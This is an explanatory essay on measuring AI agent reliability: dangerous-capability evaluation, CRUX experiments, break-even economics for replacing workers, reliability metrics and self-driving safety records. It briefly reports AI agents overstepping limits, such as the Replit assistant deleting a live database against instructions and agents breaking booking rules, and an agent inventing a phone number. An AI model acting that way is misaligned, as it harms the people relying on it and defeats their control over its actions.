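Rare successes matter for another reason when the task is an attack. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of company network once in a thousand attempts. A firm using it to test its own security would consider it useless. But criminals who make 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks for dangerous abilities. Broadly, a framework describes such an ability, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to certain safeguards before it releases a model that has it. Evaluators therefore test whether the model can ever do the task, not whether it usually does. To get the best performance they can, they give the model good tools and repeated attempts, and often use a version that doesn't refuse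 dangerous requests. They treat a single success as a warning, and may recommend the safeguards even if the model only comes close.

This caution makes sense because missing an ability could lead to deaths, while a false alarm delays a product or adds safeguards it didn't need. A better scaffold can also raise a low success rate without any change to the model.

Failures are also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, excluding a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and even those prove little if every attempt used the same bad prompt.

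Counting the best of many attempts can still overstate the danger, because attackers also need a way to tell which attempt worked. Hackers find out quickly whether they have got into a network, so they can keep trying. Someone without training who asks a model how to make a poison can't tell which answers are right. If one answer in a hundred is right, collecting a thousand answers doesn't help, because whichever one the person picks still has a 1% chance of being right. Testing an answer takes time and materials, and may injure the person or attract the police. Someone who can run only three tests has about a 3% chance of success, even though the model's pass@100 is 63%.

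This is a good reason to lower the estimate of the risk, but not to ignore rare successes. Some attackers are experts who would recognise a correct answer. Others can test a plan one stage at a time and correct each mistake before going on. A failed attack may also kill people. And if 500 people each have a 1% chance of success, about five will succeed. For attacks whose success is obvious, pass@k seems the right measure. For other attacks, evaluators should also report the success rate on a single attempt and test how well people without expertise can pick out the right answers.

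### An app in the App Store

One success can also be enough when an evaluation is meant to give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues defend open-world evaluations for this reason. These are long, realistic tasks that researchers run once or a few times and judge by reading closely what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX, a project to run them regularly.

Some researchers argue that benchmarks can mislead in both directions. A task that is precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a high score may not predict success on messier work. A low score may only mean that a website blocked the agent. In a single long run, a researcher can remove such an obstacle and record the intervention, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

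The iPhone app in CRUX's first experiment was a simple one for breathing exercises. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and gave it a Mac and accounts with Apple, Google and the code-hosting site GitHub. They spent about eight hours and $50 on the setup and did two dry runs. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

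The agent made two errors, forgetting the credentials and inventing a phone number, and only the first needed a person's help. People stepped in four other times, but only because of Apple's rules or faults in the setup, such as a scaffold crash. The app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

Of the $1,000 that the app cost, only $25 was spent on building and submitting it. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved it. The $25 matters most to a spammer, because the setup is needed only once and checking could be far less frequent. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each published app would cost about $250, and the spammer would learn from Apple's decision which attempts had worked. Apple therefore had reason to prepare without knowing the success rate, and the researchers informed it four weeks before they published.

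Kapoor and colleagues state that a single run like this doesn't measure reliability, and that it can't rank agents, because two runs of one agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app, so the experiment also didn't test whether the agent could have answered them. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators who can afford it to also report pass@k or the success rate for a given budget.

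### Two research papers

The second CRUX study, by Kirgis and colleagues, tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then had the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

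They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. In each case Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The reviewers rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. Of the 11 collaborators on the study who answered the question beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked judgment about the research. One of them had to design an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. It considered six approaches and gave up on each within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for was impossible. Its reviewer called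 this "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had a separate AI reviewer to check their work, which saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

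Two rejected papers can't show that no agent could have written a good one. To check whether the choice of model and scaffold explained the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent failed in much the same ways, except that it overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the original run had underspent.

That still makes only five runs on two papers, including two early trials. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. Reading the logs is also a large job, since the agent and its helpers generated 13 million tokens in one run that *Transect* (2026) examines.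 In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, the researchers call their findings tentative. They plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Fable 5, which they couldn't use for this study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

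## When a system is reliable enough to replace a person

Mathematicians can discard an agent's failed proofs, but an accounting firm pays for every wrong return it files. The firm also pays for its accountants' salaries and mistakes. Whether the agent can replace them therefore depends partly on which costs less, and the same agent may be good enough for one client but not for another.

### The break-even success rate

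Suppose an accountant costs $100 per return and gets 1% of returns wrong, while the agent costs $2. If a wrong return costs the firm $1,000, the accountant's full cost is $110 per return: $100 in pay and an average of $10 for mistakes. An agent with failure rate f costs 2 + 1,000f dollars per return. The two costs are equal when f is 10.8%, so the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 89.2% of the time. In general,

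highest acceptable failure rate = person's error rate + (person's price − system's price) ÷ cost of an error

With the same accountant and the same prices, the success rate that the agent needs depends on the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| $10,000 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| $100,000 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
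| $1,000,000 | 1.01% | 98.99% |

As errors get more expensive, the required rate approaches 99%, the accountant's own success rate, but never reaches it, because the agent is cheaper. The agent's low price makes up for frequent failures when errors cost little, but when they cost a lot, it can fail only about as often as the accountant does. If the accountant got 5% of returns wrong instead of 1%, the agent would need a success rate of only 94.9% at $100,000 per error. Making the agent cheaper barely lowers the required rate, since even a free one would need 89.0% when an error costs $1,000.

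The formula assumes that the agent's mistakes cost as much as the accountant's. If they cost three times as much, say $300,000 instead of $100,000, the agent needs a success rate of 99.6%, which means it has to be more reliable than the accountant. An agent's mistakes can also come all at once. A firm with 300 clients and a 1% error rate pays for about three wrong returns a year. If the agent misreads a new tax rule for every client, the firm has 300 wrong returns in one season, as many as it would otherwise have in about 100 years.

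The firm can't avoid these costs by blaming the software. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

### The cost of checking

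The obvious remedy for an unreliable agent is to have someone check its work. Suppose the agent gets 90% of tax returns right, a wrong return costs $1,000, and a reviewer catches four out of five wrong returns. An accountant redoes the ones the reviewer catches, at the usual full cost of $110 each. Out of every 100 returns, the agent gets 90 right, an accountant redoes 8, and the firm unknowingly files 2 wrong ones.

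| Who prepares the return | Average cost per return |
|---|---|
| Accountant | $110.00 |
| Agent, without review | $102.00 |
| Agent, with a $30 review | $60.80 |
| Agent, with an $80 review | $110.80 |

A quick review is well worth its cost here, but an $80 review cancels the whole saving. The two accountants who checked the furniture maker's return line by line could easily have cost that much.

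The errors that the reviewer misses matter more when each one is expensive. At $100,000 per error, the two missed returns in every hundred add $2,000 to the average cost of a return, while the accountant's full cost is only $1,100. The firm shouldn't use this agent for such clients even if the review is free. With errors this expensive, it would probably have somebody review the accountant's returns too. If both get the same $30 review, the agent needs a success rate of 98.5%, only slightly below the 98.9% it needs when neither is reviewed.

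The calculation changes completely if the check never misses an error. The firm can then try the agent first and call in an accountant only when it fails, which saves money if

success rate > (system's price + price of the check) ÷ person's full cost

If the agent costs $2, the check costs $30 and the full cost is $110, the agent needs to succeed only 29% of the time to break even. An agent that fails most of the time can therefore be worth using where mistakes are obvious. Where mistakes are hidden and expensive, even an agent that is right 98% of the time can lose money. This helps explain why programmers adopted AI coding assistants early. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a programmer reviews the assistant's suggestions before they take effect.

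### Four things an average leaves out

These calculations use a single failure rate and a single cost per error for each agent, but agents with the same failure rate can differ greatly in value. Suppose the agent that is right 90% of the time could flag exactly the returns it had got wrong. The firm would give those to an accountant and file the rest unread, at an average cost of $2 + 0.1 × $110, or $13 per return, compared with $102 without the flags.

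In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues try to measure such differences by scoring agents from 0 to 1 on four dimensions of reliability. The fourth, "safety", here means only that failures do limited harm.

| Dimension | What the researchers compare | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs of the same task | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed and normal conditions | Changed accuracy ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
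| Predictability | The agent's confidence and its results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
| Severity of failure | Broken rules and the harm they do | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

In the consistency formula, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so two successes also score 0.04, one scores 0.36, and none scores 1. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. The score is designed to measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, separately from how often it is right, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is good. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents was right 16.7% of the time but had the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes.

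Running each task only five times also flatters erratic agents. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0. However, five runs can't split evenly, and chance makes some of the splits quite lopsided. For k runs of a task whose true success rate is p, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) ÷ k

so with five runs the agent would score 0.2 on average. The outcome score makes up a third of the consistency score. The other two thirds depend on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

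Robustness matters because a firm that measures an agent's success rate wants that rate to hold later. The researchers test the agent with reworded instructions, a different data format, and failing tools. They divide its accuracy in each test by its original accuracy, then average the three ratios. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when they reword the instructions scores 0.9 on that part.

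The difference between the $13 agent and the $102 one is predictability. In the formula, the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that gets 90% of returns right and reports 90% confidence in each scores 0.91, although its confidence doesn't help the firm choose which returns to review. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The tracker's scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which was right 80% of the time, is tied for the lowest. The firm could save something by first reviewing the returns the agent was least confident about, but none of these agents comes close to flagging exactly its own mistakes.

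The fourth formula is a weighted count of broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or charging the wrong amount. A language model finds the violations and rates each one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The researchers leave this score out of their overall average because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The weights can also hide serious harm, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low one, while deleting a client's records may cost a thousand times as much as misnaming a folder. A firm that knows its own costs should use those as weights instead.

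### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The final version of the study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark was GAIA, which has 165 questions that call for web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. In separate tests, they gave the models five rewordings of each task and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

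Overall reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their overall success rate and broke fewer rules, but their consistency improved little. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

Comparing the two trends directly exaggerates the gap, because even a poor agent gets a high reliability score. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability could rise by at most 0.31 from its lowest score, so it could not match accuracy's 63-point range. A fairer comparison measures each range as a share of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one. That share is 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less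 than the raw scores suggest.

The first version of the study covered 14 models released up to January 2026. The update added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The study doesn't cover the Claude Fable models or GPT-6 Astra.

The update also corrected the consistency formula, which had overestimated the variation between runs and given a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored no higher than one that succeeded three times. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in the first version and from 55% to 87% on the corrected tracker, though the mix of models had also changed.

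The Princeton researchers had to repair the GAIA test. Agents could find the answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites. They also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because necessary software was missing. The formula treats these repeated failures as perfectly consistent, so a broken test can make an agent seem more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues, in their essay on the first version, gave three reasons why they might be wrong to see reliability as a lasting barrier. One was that their choice of measures was partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Another was that accuracy might become so high that the pattern of the remaining failures no longer matters. They doubted this because they thought agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time.

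The break-even formula suggests that this range is right for some jobs and much too strict for others. An agent that replaces an accountant who errs on 1% of returns never needs to be 99.9% reliable, unless its mistakes cost more than the accountant's. But if the accountant errs on one return in 10,000 and an error costs $1 million, the agent needs to be 99.98% reliable.

Their third reason was that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. If reliability kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They expected it to level off, because they thought going from 99% to 99.9% would be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The lack of improvement on GAIA fits their expectation, but four new models are too few to show whether they were right.

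### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that people had done for money, whereas both Princeton benchmarks use tasks that somebody invented or selected for testing. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

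An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. A project passes if human evaluators judge that the result is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

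That is very fast progress on paid work. With this many projects, the 95% confidence interval around 41.3% is roughly 35% to 48%, so the lead over the other models can't be due to chance.

The 41.3% automation rate applies only to the kinds of project tested, so it isn't the share of all freelance work that no longer needs people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to a client, physical work such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The client also has to work out which results are good. For a $200 project, trying the agent first would save money if the agent and a dependable check together cost less than about $83 (41.3% of $200). That is plausible for a short animation but not for a building plan that only an architect can check.

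Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI would lower the cost of completing all the projects. They use the cheapest successful method for each project, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which attempts succeeded. The automation rate was 2.5%, so nearly every attempt failed, and a client's real saving would have been smaller and could easily have been negative.

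The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The same level of agreement would be much stronger evidence of consistent judgment now that an agent passes 41% of the projects.

### Research tasks handed to agents

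OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers delegated to agents in their own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work made a large difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

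Success here means that nobody had to step in. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Counting those tasks as successes therefore gives a success rate more than twice the unaided rate. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It changed its method for the November comparison, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

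The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It will rise if they learn which tasks suit the agents, even if the agents don't improve, and it may fall if they become more ambitious while the agents get better. OpenAI warned that the change since March doesn't isolate a change in ability. The 46% figure also isn't the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could do, since nobody knows how the agents would have done on the tasks researchers kept for themselves.

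Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so comparing them doesn't show which company's agents are better.

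OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite a success rate below half. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgment. Both reactions make sense if a researcher can quickly recognise a bad result and try again. An agent can then be valuable to the people who supervise it even if it can't replace them.

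Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they use for people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points in the grading scheme. This is not the share of tasks they completed, and a chart that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be unusable.

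The freelance projects and the delegated research tasks are close to real work, but they leave out most of what the accounting firm would need for its calculation. The published rates don't show whether an agent would succeed again at the same task, how much harm its failures would have done, or how long it took somebody to notice them. There is also no human success rate to compare them with. In the Remote Labor Index, every freelancer's work counts as a success because Mazeika and colleagues collected only finished projects that met the brief. Other freelancers given the same briefs would sometimes fall short, miss the deadline or never deliver.

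### Targets in aviation and industry

Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants set reliability targets according to how bad a failure would be. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite the SIL 4 standard for industrial safety equipment, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

Nobody could confirm such figures just by running the system and counting failures. By the rule of three, confirming the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Even the industrial figure would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore also study how each part can fail, require critical software to respond identically every time, and build in a safe mode for when something goes wrong.

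These methods depend on knowing what counts as a failure, what conditions the system will face, and how often it will face them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that all three are poorly defined for AI agents, which may encounter any website, tool or instruction. They present their scores as a first step towards that kind of engineering, not a substitute for it.

Comparing an agent's 90% success rate directly with one failure in a billion would also be misleading, because the aviation target covers only catastrophes, while a benchmark usually counts a wrong date as a failure. A closer equivalent of a crash would be something like the incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Comparing agents with aircraft would require counting both such incidents and the hours that agents worked without one.

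### How reliable are people?

People do seem extraordinarily reliable at avoiding disasters. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, a blogger estimates how rarely they make a fatal mistake by dividing the number of deaths or crashes by the number of chances to cause one:

| Activity | Observed rate | Assumed chances to cause a disaster | Implied rate of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | One death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
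| Commercial flying | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights a year | 100 per flight | About 1 in a billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |

The blogger says these estimates are rough and argues that it will be hard for AI to match them. The reason given is that researchers mostly design models to perform well on average, while dangerous jobs require very good performance even in the worst case.

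The results depend on the third column, which is a guess. The bigger problem is that the calculation counts only fatal mistakes. Several readers replied that drivers make errors all the time and correct them before anything happens. If only one bad driving decision in a thousand is fatal, the same death rate implies one bad decision in every ten million instead of every ten billion. One reader recalled, without giving a source, that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to fix it.

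Other readers attributed much of people's reliability to their surroundings. Engineers design roads and cars so that a small slip doesn't cause a crash, and surgery became safer as tools, training and procedures improved. In an office, a colleague may spot a wrong figure, or a client may query a bill that looks too high. People have shaped jobs around the mistakes they make, so an agent that makes different ones may get past all of these safeguards.

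One objection is that an employer doesn't need to know where the reliability comes from. If a trained surgeon in a modern hospital rarely kills a patient and an AI system in the same hospital would do so more often, the hospital should keep the surgeon. This is right, but it only supports comparing people and systems that work in the same setting, with the same chance to check and correct their work. A test that compares an agent's single unsupervised try with the finished work of an office full of colleagues holds the agent to a harsher standard.

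We can also infer very little from the death rates about how reliably people prepare tax returns. Failures in ordinary office work often matter so little that nobody counts them. When researchers do count, people can look much less reliable. METR's testers completed only about a fifth of 16-hour tasks, though often for reasons unrelated to the work. Good records support the view that people are unusually reliable at avoiding deaths on roads and in aircraft, but that view is largely an assumption for most of the jobs that firms now consider giving to agents.

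The accounting firm could measure the human error rate instead of assuming it, by having a second accountant redo a random sample of old returns without seeing the originals. But a human's error rate is as hard to measure precisely as an agent's. If the second accountant finds one wrong return in a sample of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. If each error costs $100,000, the agent would then need a success rate somewhere between 94.5% and 99.9%.

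## How a first success becomes dependable, and how long that takes

Suppose the accounting firm's agent gets 80% of returns right and would need to get 98% right to replace an accountant. One of the accountants is about to retire, and the partners have to decide whether to hire a successor or wait for a better agent. One partner thinks the wait will be short:

1. The first correct return showed that the method works.
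2. What remains is engineering.
3. Engineering is predictable.
4. Therefore, the agent will soon be dependable.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because work can be predictable and still slow. The premises have problems too. The first return shows that "the method works" only in the sense that it worked once. It can't show that the same method will work nearly every time once engineers have refined it. The second premise is false if nobody knows how to remove the cause of the remaining failures. For example, the agent might fail whenever a document is missing and somebody has to notice and ring the client. Getting better at reading complete ledgers would then never lift it above 80%. The third premise is doubtful because engineers forecast best when they have built something similar before, and a first success is by definition new.

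### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who later wrote a history of it, compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going. People who reason this way assume that the last step resembles the first, and they may overlook a serious obstacle in between.

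Dreyfus was attacking the claim that AI researchers were on their way to human-like intelligence. In 2012 he still saw no reason to think they were getting any closer to it, a view few people hold now. But the logical point doesn't depend on his pessimism.

The objection has less force against the partner than against the researchers Dreyfus had in mind, because the partner only wants the agent to repeat something it has already done at least once. The partner commits the fallacy only by assuming that whatever produced the first 80% will also produce the rest. A series of measurements would be better evidence. If three successive versions of the agent had scored 60%, 70% and 80%, the partner would be extrapolating from a trend, though the trend could still level off.

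### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each additional "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work. Engineers call a 90% success rate one nine, 99% two nines and 99.9% three nines, so a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first. Karpathy thinks the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or about one every two years.

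Dmitri Dolgov, co-CEO of the self-driving company Waymo, seems to think the later nines cost far more. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of one of his talks, a working demo is at best 1% of the work, and further nines take about ten times as much effort. The two rules give very different totals:

| Success rate | Total work if every nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs ten times the last |
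|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1,111 |

For a product that needs three nines, the demo is a third of the work by Karpathy's rule and 0.9% by Dolgov's.

Neither man gives measurements, and which rule is closer to the truth probably depends on how the failures arise. If an improvement removes nine tenths of all remaining failures, whatever their cause, then each extra nine of reliability takes one more such improvement, as Karpathy says. Adding a second checker might achieve this if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's.

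But engineers may have to repair the causes one at a time, and there may be many more rare causes than common ones. For example, ten common causes might together spoil 9% of returns, a hundred rarer causes 0.9%, and a thousand still rarer ones 0.09%. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would then take ten repairs, reaching 99.9% would take a hundred more, and reaching 99.99% another thousand.

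Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many test attempts to confirm, even if achieving it doesn't take ten times as much work. By the rule of three, confirming 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row. Even finding a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts takes 1,000 attempts on average.

The number of nines also depends on what counts as one attempt. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel calculates that a job of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time. With 99.9% at each step, the job succeeds 99% of the time. A job with ten times as many steps needs about one more nine at every step to succeed as often.

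### From a minivan to a taxi service

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a first success that was slow to become dependable. Karpathy traces the first demonstrations to the 1980s. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan. According to The Robot Report, the computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes. In the same decade, a Mercedes built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich controlled its own steering, throttle and brakes and drove long distances in heavy traffic.

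The 98.2% is a share of miles, so although it is close to two nines, it doesn't show how often the car completes a journey without help. That is what a passenger wants to know, and on this journey the car needed help several times. The minivan's software used road markings, road edges, ruts and the car ahead to find the lane. It failed on newly paved roads without markings, in low sun and in shadows.

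Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that the team expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. The forecast was fairly close, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the trip. In 2015 Pomerleau correctly predicted commercial vehicles in five or ten years. *Look, Ma, No Hands* also points out that self-driving cars in 2015 relied on detailed digital maps that hadn't existed in 1995. The minivan's method was therefore not the one that eventually worked, which counts against the partner's first premise.

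A successful demonstration led Karpathy to expect self-driving cars too soon. In a talk quoted in Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*, he describes a 2013 ride with a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. The car drove for about 30 minutes on highways and streets around Palo Alto without anyone having to intervene, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. But if the ride covered 15 miles, then by the rule of three it was consistent with a car that needed help every five miles on average.

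### How many miles would prove it?

A car that almost never needs help may still be unsafe, and deaths are too rare to measure their rate in test drives. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the arithmetic behind the rule of three to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its cars are safe.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million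 miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before they put them on sale. Most of the evidence therefore had to come after release. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, report that Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

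| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The 82% for injuries is much more certain because it is based on over 180 crashes. By that measure, the cars are between five and six times as safe as people, an improvement of less than one nine.

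Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, could not compare the crash records directly, because until June 2025 companies had to report even tiny bumps, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. So the researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

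According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage count and crash reports.

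Counting all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than people in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they crashed 4% more often. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but it counts only crashes with injuries, covers a longer period and adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

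### What the driving record leaves out

Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, Quartz (2026) reports. A car that can't determine which lane to take can also stop and request help from a remote worker. Karpathy told Patel that companies haven't really removed the driver, only moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. The safety record is therefore that of the cars, maps and staff together.

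Waymo's history alone also gives too short an estimate of the usual delay between a first success and a dependable service, because some companies never get that far. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that helped to end other companies' programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. General Motors closed Cruise's taxi programme in December 2024. Both companies had cars that could drive themselves, but neither turned them into a dependable service.

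### Raising a success rate

The quickest way to raise a success rate is to give the system easier work. Suppose four fifths of the firm's clients are simple, and the agent gets 95% of their returns right but only 20% of the other clients' returns. Its overall success rate is 80%. If the firm gives it only the simple clients, that rate immediately rises to 95%, though somebody still has to handle the rest. Waymo did something similar by starting in Phoenix and keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the early years.

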